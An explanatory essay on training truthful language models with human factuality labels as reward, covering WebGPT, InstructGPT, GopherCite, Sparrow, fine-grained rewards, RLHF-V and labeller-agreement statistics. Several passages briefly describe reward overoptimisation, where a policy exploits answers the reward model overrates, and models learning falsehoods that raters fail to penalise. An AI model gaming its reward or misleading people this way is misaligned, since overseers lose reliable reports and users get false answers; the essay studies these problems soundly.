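# Human factuality labels as a reward signal for truthful language models, and the harm done by label noise

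## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently on almost any subject, but they state falsehoods as confidently as facts. Developers can reduce these errors in several ways. The most direct is to pay people, called *labellers*, to judge how accurate the model's outputs are, and then train the model to produce outputs that labellers would rate highly. Each judgment is a *factuality label*, which can be a score, a verdict on a single statement or a choice between two answers.

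In a March 2022 forum post, Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked other people, including those who knew little about machine learning, to design precise procedures for scoring the factual accuracy of a text. He argued that the most straightforward way to make a language model more accurate is to have humans evaluate its accuracy and to optimise those evaluations, for instance with reinforcement learning (training by reward). The labellers then need a procedure that leaves as little as possible to interpretation, because *label noise*, meaning errors that vary unpredictably from one labeller or occasion to the next, harms both the training of the model and the monitoring of the labellers.

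Hilton asserted both harms in half a sentence of the post and offered no evidence for either. He had relevant experience, having just co-led the work on WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web and answered questions with references. But he did not say how large the two harms are or what reduces them.

### Why predicting text does not make a model truthful

A language model begins its training by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. This trains it to give high probability to whatever people would write next, so it favors true statements only to the extent that people write them.

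Training a language model to imitate text produces two kinds of falsehood. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, one of the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, a test that invites popular misconceptions. The largest version answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. This is an *imitative falsehood*, because the answer is common in the training text and the training objective therefore favours it. When asked to multiply 1241 by 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152,643. This is a *non-imitative falsehood*, because the model had not learned multiplication well enough and was not repeating a common error. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues) distinguishes the two by whether they would persist with unlimited data and computing power. Imitative falsehoods would, because the objective rewards them. Non-imitative falsehoods result from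 a failure to meet the objective, and they include most *hallucinations*, plausible statements that the model has made up.

If that is right, a larger model should make fewer multiplication errors but repeat superstitions more often. Lin and colleagues found something like this. The smallest GPT-3 answered the mirror question with "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. A middle-sized one answered that the mirror would break into a million pieces, and only the largest predicted bad luck. Across the whole test, the best model was truthful on 58% of questions, against 94% for a human participant. Some of that gap arose because the researchers had removed many questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. The trend with size is less easily explained this way, since it also appeared in model families that weren't used to choose the questions. All of these models date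 from between 2019 and 2021 and had little or no training beyond prediction, so the results show what prediction alone rewards but don't measure the truthfulness of current assistants.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model fitted to error-free text can still be expected to produce errors. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has never seen, but it will still state a date confidently because it imitates text that does. The proof compares the model's error rate when writing with its error rate at an easier task, sorting valid statements from invalid ones in an even mixture. Apart from some small corrections, the first rate is at least twice the second. If the model has no means of knowing a birthday, it will sort dates wrongly half the time, so nearly every date it writes will be wrong. If a fifth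 of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model can be expected to give false answers for at least a fifth of birthdays. These errors are non-imitative falsehoods by the definition in *WebGPT*, since they would disappear with unlimited training text, which nobody has.

### Rating answers instead of copying them

One remedy is to pay people to write good answers and train the model to reproduce them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The examples are better, but the model is still trained only to match them. In a reference answer of a hundred words, the crucial date may be one or two words, and the objective gives it no special weight. A labeller who rates accuracy can fail the whole answer if that date is wrong. Nakano and colleagues said of their own project that training on human demonstrations does not directly optimise the quality of answers and is unlikely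 to take a model far beyond the people it copies.

Rating changes what the model has to do to succeed. In outline, the training runs in a loop of four steps.

1. **Output.** The model receives a question and writes an answer. It chooses its words partly at random, so over many attempts it produces better and worse answers.
2. **Rating.** A labeller judges how accurate the answer is.
3. **Reward.** The judgment becomes a number, higher for a more accurate answer.
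4. **Update.** The training algorithm adjusts the model slightly, so that answers like the well-rewarded ones become more likely. Then the loop starts again.

Only the second step concerns accuracy. In *Truthful AI*, a long study of how society might set standards of truthfulness for AI systems, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) describe much the same loop with clicks on a headline or donations to a campaign as the reward. They expect such a system to learn to produce falsehoods wherever people fail to penalise them, possibly without its owner noticing. If careful judgments of truth supply the reward instead, the same process trains the model towards truthfulness, but the model will also learn whatever is wrong with those judgments.

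A second argument against copying has held up less well. The person who writes a reference answer knows things that the model may not, so copying the answer can train the model to assert things it has no grounds for. *TruthRL* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for truthfulness, blames supervised fine-tuning for hallucinations because it trains the model always to answer, even when unsure. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in 2023.

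Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained a small model on a mix of 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, and tracked its accuracy on other facts it had known beforehand. That accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak, but held steady when they left out the unknown facts. This fits Schulman's account, but a second result does not. New facts about invented places with realistic names did a lot of damage, while up to a million facts about entities with random codes for names did almost none. A habit of bluffing should form in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mostly interfere with similar old ones, and they cut the loss to about 2 points by holding the model's outputs close to its earlier ones during training. Their measure covers only questions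 that the model used to get right, so it does not show whether copying teaches bluffing about things the model never knew. Still, this harm looks more repairable than the older argument implied, and the case for ratings rests mainly on the point about resemblance.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) provides some direct evidence that rewarding accuracy works better than supervised fine-tuning. It describes a reward of one or zero, based on an automatic check of the answer against retrieved documents. Reinforcement learning with this reward reduced hallucinations more than supervised fine-tuning did. No human labellers took part, so the result supports optimising judgments of accuracy but does not show that people should make those judgments.

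According to *TruthRL*, rewarding only correct answers can substantially increase their number without preventing hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues explain why with the example of a school exam. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a student who guesses loses nothing and may gain a point. Whoever writes the labellers' instructions therefore has to decide how much credit to give an admission of ignorance, which facts alone can't settle.

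### Negligent falsehoods as the target

Evans and colleagues proposed that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, a more realistic standard than never being wrong. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The definition requires only that a statement is unacceptably likely to be false because judges often cannot establish that it is false, but can say that it is too doubtful to assert. It also requires that the system could have recognised the problem, because it would be unfair to penalise a system for making a statement that all the available information supported.

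They suggest judging what was feasible by comparing the system with other AI systems. Suppose a system that sells hats tells customers that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one band of it. The claim was negligent if almost all other systems of the same sort would have answered more truthfully or said they did not know. They chose not to judge a system by its own ability, since that would reward companies for deploying systems that seem weak. The standard also rises as the technology improves. GPT-3's failure at multiplication was arguably excusable in 2021, but the same answer from a leading model today would not be.

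Hilton adopted this target in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, an essay on why to build truthful language models. His main reason was that a negligent falsehood is a clear failure of *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, because the model was capable of avoiding the error. An ordinary falsehood may only mean that the model is not good enough yet. He also thought negligent falsehoods were easier to identify than other alignment failures, such as unhelpfulness or careless harm, and more closely tied to the long-term worry that AI systems might deceive people. He wanted 99.9% of a model's unhedged claims in ordinary use to be free of negligent falsehood, though he called the figure indicative.

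Hilton conceded that negligent falsehoods are more ambiguous than falsehoods in general. A labeller with an answer and some sources can judge whether a claim is likely to be false, but it is much harder to tell from the text what the model could have known. Hilton proposed settling for falsehoods that are *plausibly* negligent and judging the rest reasonably. This makes sense for a research programme, but it would be a poor instruction to give a large group of labellers.

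### Noise, systematic error and monitoring

If five parents with stopwatches time a school 100-metre race from the finish line, some will press the button a little early and some a little late. The average of their times is likely to be more accurate than a single parent's time, and the average of fifty would be better still. But if they all start their watches when they hear the gun, every time will be about three tenths of a second too short, because the sound takes that long to reach them. Averaging more times won't remove this error. The times will also agree fairly closely, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

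Label noise is random scatter in the labels, while *systematic error* is error that most labellers make in the same direction. A developer can reduce the effect of noise by paying for more labels, but correcting systematic error requires finding its cause and changing the labelling procedure.

The same ambiguous claim can produce either noise or systematic error in factuality labels. Evans and colleagues give the example that Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world, which is true of its height and false of its volume. If half the labellers think of height and half of volume, the labels are noisy. If the question was about volume and everyone thinks of height, the labellers agree perfectly but make a systematic error. An unambiguous procedure can therefore remove noise without bringing the labels closer to the truth, if it settles the ambiguity in the wrong way. Hilton's request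 guarded against this by also requiring that selecting text by its score should lead to good outcomes.

Dunn (2024) ran into both problems in *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, a student project that began as a response to Hilton's request. He found the WebGPT instructions ambiguous in many cases, then tried stricter procedures on claims he had picked to defeat them. Even a rule that required several reputable sources, plus one more that the labeller had to find, let through the claim that scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition (paranormal knowledge of the future). This example shows that careful people who follow the same clear steps can all reach the same wrong answer, though it doesn't show how often the rule fails in practice, because the claim was chosen to break it.

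Hilton also expected harm in *labeller monitoring*, which means checking whether individual labellers work carefully and competently in order to train, pay, keep or drop them. A project needs this because the work is slow and easy to skimp on, and nobody can redo all of it. In the WebGPT project, comparing two answers took about ten minutes, and five of the 56 contractors supplied around half of the data, so one careless person among those five could have spoiled a noticeable share. Nakano and colleagues gave newcomers a paid trial, checked their work by hand, and tracked how often labellers agreed with the researchers and with each other on a common set of about 100 tasks.

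Noise undermines checks of this kind. An organiser can try to identify a parent who is careless with the stopwatch by looking for the one whose times differ from the rest. But if the careful parents' times also vary widely, such a difference is weak evidence of carelessness.

Hilton called the research he was asking for a gamble. He wrote that the details of how people evaluate accuracy may turn out not to matter very much, perhaps because many procedures are good enough to avoid the very worst outcomes and the important bottlenecks lie elsewhere. He thought it would be easier to tell once people had tried. His claim about noise could still be correct even if the damage is too small, or too cheap to average away, to justify much effort on procedures. Whether that effort is justified depends on how often labellers disagree and how much damage a given amount of disagreement does.

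## From human ratings to a reward

Having labellers judge every answer that a language model writes during training would take too much time. At WebGPT's ten minutes per comparison, one labeller would need more than ten hours to find the best of 64 answers to a single question. Developers therefore collect a limited number of ratings and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict how a labeller would rate any answer. These predictions are the reward used to train the language model, known as the *policy*. Errors in the labels therefore affect the policy only through the reward model.

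WebGPT, which OpenAI published in December 2021, shows the whole process, and its developers documented nearly every step, including the ones that did not work well. It used GPT-3, which is far less capable than the models behind today's assistants, and automated checks have since taken over much of the labelling.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

GPT-3 could not use the web, so Nakano and colleagues built a text-only browser for it. At each step the model received the question, a summary of its past actions and the text of the current page. It replied with a command, such as to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. Once browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the quoted passages, which served as its references.

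Contractors first demonstrated the task by using a graphical version of the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, nearly all from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Supervised fine-tuning on these demonstrations produced an *imitation model*, which could browse and answer questions much as the contractors did.

The researchers then generated pairs of answers to the same question and asked contractors which they preferred. They collected about 21,500 of these comparisons. At ten minutes each, that is about 3,600 hours of work, or roughly two years for one person working full time. They used around 16,000 comparisons to train the reward model and kept the rest for evaluation. Contractors could rate one answer as better or much better than the other, or rate the two as equal. Training ignored the difference between "better" and "much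 better", so each comparison was reduced to A, B or a tie.

### From preferences to a score

The reward model reads a question and an answer with its references, and outputs a single number, r. The number means nothing by itself. What counts is the gap between the scores of two answers to the same question, because the gap determines the predicted probability that a labeller will prefer answer A to answer B:

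P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, it gives 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731, so labellers should choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 points gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is the *log-odds* of the preference. For a gap of 1 point, the odds are 0.731 to 0.269, or 2.72 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1. Chess ratings work the same way, with wins in place of preferences.

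The reward model starts as a copy of the imitation model, except that its last layer outputs a number instead of choosing words. Training then adjusts it to make the following quantity, the *cross-entropy loss*, as small as possible across all the comparisons:

loss = −[y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

Here P is the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A, and y is 1 if the labeller chose A, 0 if they chose B and 0.5 if they called a tie. Suppose the model scores A 1 point above B. If the labeller also prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.731, or 0.31. If the labeller prefers B, the loss is −ln 0.269, or 1.31, and training will narrow the gap. For a tie, the loss is 0.81, and scoring the answers equally would reduce it to 0.69. Over many comparisons, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often labellers make each choice. If they pick one kind of answer over another 73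 times in 100, a gap of 1 point minimises the loss.

So the gap in reward between two answers reflects how consistently labellers prefer one, not how much more accurate it is. If every labeller notices a misspelt name but only half notice a wrong drug dose, the misspelling can lower an answer's reward more than the wrong dose does.

Doubling the number of comparisons used to train the reward model raised its accuracy at predicting labellers' choices by about 1.8%, while doubling its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) raised accuracy by only about 0.4%.

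### Two ways to use the score

The simpler method is *best-of-n*. The imitation model answers the same question n times, the reward model scores each answer, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This needs no further training, but the model must generate n answers to every question. Nakano and colleagues tried n = 4, 16 and 64.

The alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself so that a single attempt is more likely to score well. They used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which improves a policy through many small updates. The policy browses, writes an answer and then receives the reward model's score.

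If that score were the only thing that counted, the policy could drift towards answers that the reward model happens to overrate. This is *overoptimisation*, where the score goes on rising while the quality it stands for falls. To limit it, the researchers charged the policy for moving away from the imitation model:

total reward = r − β ln(π / π₀)

In this formula, π is the probability the policy assigns to its answer, π₀ is the probability the imitation model assigns to the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has made an answer ten times as likely. The logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so with an illustrative β of 0.1 the policy loses 0.23 points, and the change is worthwhile only if the answer scores better by more than that. This is called a *KL penalty* because its average is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart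 two probability distributions are.

### What the ratings achieved

The best WebGPT system used the largest imitation model, with 175 billion parameters, and best-of-64 sampling, without reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, counting ties as half. We would expect a model that only copies the demonstrators to score at most 50%, though it might do better by averaging out their individual mistakes. Against the highest-voted Reddit answers, the figure was 69%. For that test, Nakano and colleagues removed the citations and hired new contractors, who received only brief instructions.

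Both figures measure overall usefulness. OpenAI said the best system's answers to ELI5 questions were about as factually accurate as the demonstrators'. The ratings had made the answers more useful overall than the demonstrations, but not clearly more accurate.

On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, 75% of the system's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. Every WebGPT model beat every GPT-3 model on both measures. When asked about the smashed mirror, the best system warned that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you. But it sometimes quoted unreliable sources, and in one such case it said that a wish can come true through the power of thought. The GPT-3 models had no browser, so the improvement combines the effects of searching, demonstrations and ratings.

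Comparing each method with the imitation model isolates the effect of the ratings. Labellers preferred the best-of-64 answers to single answers from the imitation model 68% of the time, but preferred answers from the policy trained by reinforcement learning only 58% of the time. By the preference formula, these rates correspond to gaps of about 0.75 and 0.32 points, so selection gained more than twice as much from the same reward model. Combining the methods was hardly better than selection alone.

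Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons, without testing them separately:

- Sixty-four attempts simply use more computing power on each question than one attempt does.
- The web is unpredictable. A system with many attempts can visit many more sites and judge with hindsight which visits were useful.
- Most of the comparisons involved answers from imitation models and best-of-n. The reward model had seen little of what reinforcement learning produces, so that method may have found its mistakes more easily.
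- Reinforcement learning has many settings that need tuning, and best-of-n has almost none.

They also gave two reasons why the combination disappointed. Both methods optimize against the same reward model, so they run into the same mistakes, and reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so choosing the best of 64 helps less. Much of reinforcement learning's initial apparent advantage over imitation disappeared once the researchers had tuned the imitation model properly.

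Of these reasons, the mismatch in the comparisons is the most closely related to labels. One remedy is to keep collecting ratings of the newest policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them, as several of the projects below did.

### What an overall preference leaves out

WebGPT's labellers compared answers using a tool that also let them mark how well each claim was *supported*, meaning backed by a reliable reference or by common knowledge. Training used only their final preference, not these marks. The instructions told labellers to treat unsupported information as the most important consideration, ahead of whether the answer addressed the core question, what else it offered and how well it read. But these priorities were rough, and labellers had to weigh everything in a single choice, so an answer with an unsupported claim could still win. The reward therefore reflected general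 quality, with a strong emphasis on support, rather than factual accuracy alone.

The researchers trained the reward model to predict some of the extra information alongside the preference, as an *auxiliary loss* (a second training target meant to help with the first), and found no significant improvement. However, they measured improvement by how well the reward model predicted overall preferences, so their experiment doesn't show whether a policy rewarded directly for supported claims would have been more truthful.

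InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow users' instructions, gave accuracy still less weight. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the loss is the one given above, averaged over the pairs. The labellers were supposed to take truthfulness into account, but during training the researchers put helpfulness first. The researchers asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation, explaining that they really cared about these.

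They also had labellers record whether each answer contained invented content, and used these labels to evaluate the models. The test covered closed tasks, such as summarising a text, where the answer should draw only on the material supplied. InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. That is a large drop given that truthfulness was only one of the reward's aims. But GPT-3 had been trained on neither the demonstrations nor the ratings, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two caused the drop. On TruthfulQA, Ouyang and colleagues found small but significant gains, except in their smallest model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

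### Asking whether the evidence supports the answer

Two DeepMind systems used human judgments of evidence in training. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) presented GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that reads pages from Google Search and backs its answer with a word-for-word quotation from one of them. Labellers judged whether each answer was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable reply on the topic, and whether it was *supported*, meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then chose which of two answers they preferred.

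The supervised stage used only answers judged both plausible and supported. The reward model learned to predict whether an answer would pass both tests, again as an auxiliary loss, but the reward was still a preference score, based on about 33,000 rated pairs. The table gives the share of answers that labellers judged both supported and plausible, on a set of short factual questions and on a set from ELI5.

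| GopherCite version | Short factual questions | ELI5 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one attempt | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one attempt | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised, best-of-64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with best-of-n | 74.8% (n = 64) | 66.9% (n = 16) |

Each column is based on fewer than 125 questions, with margins of error of six to eight points, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain for the short questions. Overall, as in WebGPT, reinforcement learning helped, and selecting among many attempts helped more. The reward model's score was also useful for deciding when to say "I don't know". When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the share of good answers among the rest rose above 90% for the short questions and above 80% for ELI5.

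TruthfulQA gave a very different result. Labellers judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers to be supported and plausible, but only 22.2% were true and informative, against 21.2% for the original model without search. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The share of true answers, informative or not, fell from 31.0% to 22.4%. The fall came entirely from the loss of true but uninformative replies, which made up about a tenth of the original model's answers and almost none of GopherCite's. Training had taught the system to give an answer with a quotation, and for many of these questions the web contains quotations that support the wrong answer.

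A few months later, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) collected two kinds of label for a chatbot called Sparrow, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. In one task, labellers judged whether each of several replies was plausible and whether any evidence it cited supported it, then chose the best reply. In the other, they tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. There were 23 rules, such as not giving financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. The few rules about correctness covered special cases, such as pretending to have a body, rather than factual errors in general.

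The reward was the sum of a preference score, the average of the rule scores from a second reward model, and small automatic rewards for valid and concise replies. The verdicts on evidence were not part of this sum, but the preference model learned to predict them as an auxiliary loss, as GopherCite's reward model had done. Labellers found 78% of the finished system's replies with evidence supported and plausible, compared with 61% for an untrained version that was given only written examples of good behaviour and had to search every time. Much of this improvement came without reinforcement learning. The untrained version reached 70% when it could choose whether to search, and 71% with best-of-8. Supervised fine-tuning with best-of-8 reached 76%, which is within the margin of error of the final result.

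Glaese and colleagues checked whether Sparrow's replies were true, as well as whether the evidence supported them. Some of the team compared Sparrow's claims in 100 conversations with outside sources, and rated around 80% of its answers true or mostly true. The labellers had been asking ordinary factual questions, and the team warned that anyone looking for errors would find them easily.

### Rewards for single sentences and corrections

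All of these systems gave the policy one score for a whole answer. If a five-sentence answer scores badly, the score doesn't show which sentence was at fault, and the policy has to learn that from many examples. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had labellers mark the exact words that were wrong. Their model was much smaller and answered each question from passages supplied with it. Labellers marked anything irrelevant or repetitive, any fact that the passages contradicted or did not confirm, and any missing information.

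Each kind of error had its own reward model. The factuality model gives every sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. Training multiplies this score by 0.5 and applies it at the end of the sentence, so the penalty falls where the error is. An answer of four correct sentences therefore gets 2 points for factuality, and a false sentence among the four lowers the total to 1. Because every additional correct sentence adds half a point, this reward favours long answers. The relevance reward limits this effect. When the researchers removed it, answers grew by about three quarters and the model copied large parts of the passages.

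Wu and colleagues counted the sentences that the factuality reward model classified as free of error. The share was 74.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 78.1% after reinforcement learning on overall preferences and 81.6% with the separate rewards. These figures would be weak evidence on their own, because the policy with separate rewards was trained to score well on that reward model, which agreed with labellers on only 77.8% of sentences. But labellers who checked answers to 200 questions also found the fewest factual errors with the separate rewards. Marking errors and comparing answers each took labellers about six minutes per question. The error labels were also easier to predict than the overall preferences. A reward model trained on those preferences matched labellers' choices only 57.2% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

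The most informative test removed the factuality reward and kept the rewards for relevance and completeness. On the questions used for this test, the share of sentences judged free of error fell from 82.5% to 64.0%, below the 73.5% measured before any reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell because the model learned to answer directly without relying on the passages. At least in a model of this size, training for other good qualities can reduce accuracy if the reward leaves accuracy out.

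*The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) describes a reward based almost entirely on factuality. The reward model was trained on answers with and without hallucinations, and PPO then used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models. Hallucinations fell clearly on biomedical and general questions but only mildly on scientific ones.

Labellers can also correct an error instead of marking it. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, worked with a model that describes images and answers questions about them, often mentioning things that aren't there. Labellers rewrote the wrong parts of about 1,400 answers, changing between two and three passages in each. Each original and its correction form a pair in which the correction is preferred. Since the two texts are otherwise identical, the preference is very unlikely to depend on length or style.

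This project used a form of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) instead of a separate reward model. DPO keeps the preference formula but replaces the score r with β ln(π / π₀), the quantity WebGPT uses as its penalty. Training on a pair makes the corrected answer more likely and the original answer less likely, relative to the starting model. Yu and colleagues gave the corrected passages five times the weight of the unchanged text.

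The share of answers that described objects wrongly fell from 33.6% to 21.9% on a test of 146 items, a relative drop of 34.8%. The share with any kind of error fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. About half of this second drop came from extra fine-tuning on an existing set of questions about images, which had already reduced the figure to 65.1% without the corrections. That fine-tuning did not reduce the errors about objects, so the corrections probably caused the drop in those.

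With only 200 corrections, the model hallucinated about as often as it did after training on 2,200 overall rankings from another project. The two sets of labels covered different answers, so this does not cleanly compare corrections with rankings. Yu and colleagues say fewer corrections were needed partly because they give more direct feedback and partly because they are less ambiguous: labellers often could not agree on which of two long, partly wrong descriptions was better, but a wrong detail gave them something definite to fix.

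## How much factuality labellers disagree, and why

Labellers disagree even when they judge single facts, and they disagree more when they judge a whole answer. In the WebGPT project, two labellers comparing the same answers disagreed about a quarter of the time, even though Nakano and colleagues had designed the procedure to keep label noise low. Some of that disagreement comes from mistakes, and some from questions that careful people can reasonably answer differently.

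### Where disagreement comes from

Labellers often disagree because the task is ambiguous. For example, they might have to judge the claim that the Titanic sank on 14 April 1912. The ship hit the iceberg late that evening and sank early the next morning. If their only instruction is to decide whether the claim is "accurate", one labeller may pass it as close enough and another may fail it. A holistic question, such as which of two answers is better, makes the task more ambiguous, because labellers must also decide how much the date matters.

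WebGPT's labellers had the narrower task of judging whether each claim was supported, but people differ over which references are reliable. Suppose an answer says that turmeric eases joint pain and cites a supplement shop's website, which describes a real trial. Some labellers will accept the page because of the trial, and others will reject it because it belongs to a shop. Nakano and colleagues described their rules for rating sources as difficult judgment calls and did not expect everyone to agree with them.

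The verdict on a claim can depend on the source used to check it. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic checker twice on the same claims from AI-written biographies, first with web search results as evidence and then with the person's Wikipedia article. The verdict changed for about a quarter of the claims, mostly because the web results confirmed claims that the Wikipedia article did not.

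The limits of common knowledge are also unclear. A labeller who has cooked in the mountains needs no reference for the claim that water boils at a lower temperature there, but one who has never heard this may mark it unsupported.

Labellers can also disagree about answers that mix true and false claims. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes in physics" has the birthplace and the number of prizes right, but one prize was for chemistry. One labeller might call the sentence false and another might call it mostly true. Labellers can judge each claim separately, but they first have to agree on where one claim ends and the next begins. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), two people split three German administrative documents into single facts, and their agreement remained highly variable even after the researchers had revised the detailed guidelines several times.

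Labellers also need a rule for facts that change over time. When Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT with old Reddit answers, they told labellers to accept anything that had been accurate at some point in the last ten years. Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all valid answers to "Who is the US president?" Without such a rule, some labellers would judge by today's facts and others by the facts when the question was asked.

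A difficult item has a right answer, but the labeller lacks the knowledge or time to find it. For example, the claim that ibuprofen is a safe painkiller for people taking warfarin is false, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. A pharmacist would spot the error at once, but many other people would not.

Careless errors are ones the labeller could easily have avoided. For example, an answer may date the Treaty of Versailles to 1918 while its own reference gives 1919, and a labeller in a hurry may not compare the two. Carelessness is hard to separate from difficulty, because demanding work tires people and tired people make careless mistakes. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) observed that labellers' attention faded over long sessions on AI-written research reports, which can contain hundreds of claims.

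It is hard to say which cause matters most. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked 33 graduate students to judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers for overall quality, with deliberately vague instructions. The same two students judged each pair twice, once by scoring each answer separately and once by choosing between the two. The sets of strongly disputed pairs from the two rounds overlapped by only about a quarter, though pairs that were hard to judge should have caused disagreement in both. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the pair being judged. But with only two labels per pair in each round, many disagreements arise by chance, so the overlap would be small even if some pairs were much harder to judge than others.

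The same student's choices in the two formats matched only 60% of the time, about as often as the choices of two different students working in the same format (59%). Much of the disagreement therefore did not come from lasting differences of opinion between people.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports how often its researchers agreed with each other when comparing summaries. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, so agreement depends partly on the item. When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion may correct oversights and settle differences in standards, but people may also simply give in. Huang and colleagues noticed that labellers working slightly outside their field often deferred to the main expert, which can raise agreement without making the labels more correct.

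### Correcting for chance

The *agreement rate* is the share of items that two people label the same way. It can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose Ana and Ben check the same 100 claims, and each marks 90 of them as supported.

| | Ben: supported | Ben: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: supported | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Ana: not supported | 8 | 2 | 10 |
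| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 claims, which sounds good. But if both had handed out their labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on about 82: 81 that both called supported (0.9 × 0.9) and one that both called unsupported (0.1 × 0.1). *Cohen's kappa*, or κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as expected by chance. Ana and Ben's κ is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If they had each used each label 50 times and still agreed on 84 claims, chance agreement would have been 50% and κ would have been 0.68.

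*Krippendorff's alpha* is a similar measure, equal to 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike κ, it works with more than two labellers and with missing labels, and it can give large differences in scores more weight than small ones.

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse which of two labelling tasks shows more agreement. In an audit by Amatya and colleagues, two people agreed on 84.2% of claims when judging whether the claims were relevant to the question, and on 82.1% when judging whether Wikipedia supported them. But κ, which corrects for chance, was lower for relevance (0.54) than for support (0.64). The two people had marked most claims as relevant, so they would have agreed on relevance about 66% of the time by chance, compared with 50% for support.

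### From agreement to accuracy

Training depends on how often labels are right, which agreement does not measure directly. With some assumptions, however, we can work out accuracy from agreement. Suppose that there are two possible labels, that one of them is right, and that each labeller picks it with the same probability a, regardless of what the other does. Both are right with probability a², and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)². With only two options, two wrong labels must be the same, so the labellers agree in both cases:

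agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives:

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

WebGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The square root of 0.46 is 0.678, so a is about 0.84. Each label would then be wrong about 16% of the time, which is the *flip rate*, ε. The labellers disagree more often than that, 27% of the time, because either one can make the mistake. (The equation has a second solution, a = 0.16, but that would mean the labellers were usually wrong.)

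The same reasoning applies when people have different accuracies. WebGPT's labellers agreed with the researchers 74% of the time. If the labellers were right 84% of the time, the researchers were right about 85% of the time, so the researchers' labels were only slightly more accurate.

Ana and Ben's 84% agreement implies that each is right about 91% of the time, despite their low κ. Their table is consistent with a batch in which only one or two of the 100 claims actually lack support. Eight or nine of the ten claims Ana marked unsupported would then be false alarms. Labellers who are accurate overall can still be poor at identifying unsupported claims when such claims are rare.

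In practice, labellers often break the assumptions. Ties add a third option, and the measured agreement depends heavily on how one counts them. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students could choose answer A, answer B or neither. When they chose between answers directly, two students made the same choice for 59% of the pairs and opposite choices for 19%. In the other 22%, one student preferred an answer and the other chose neither. Agreement is 59% if these pairs count as disagreements, 70% if they count as half an agreement, as Nakano and colleagues counted them, and 81% if they count as agreements. Under the formula, these rates imply accuracies of 71%, 82% and 89%.

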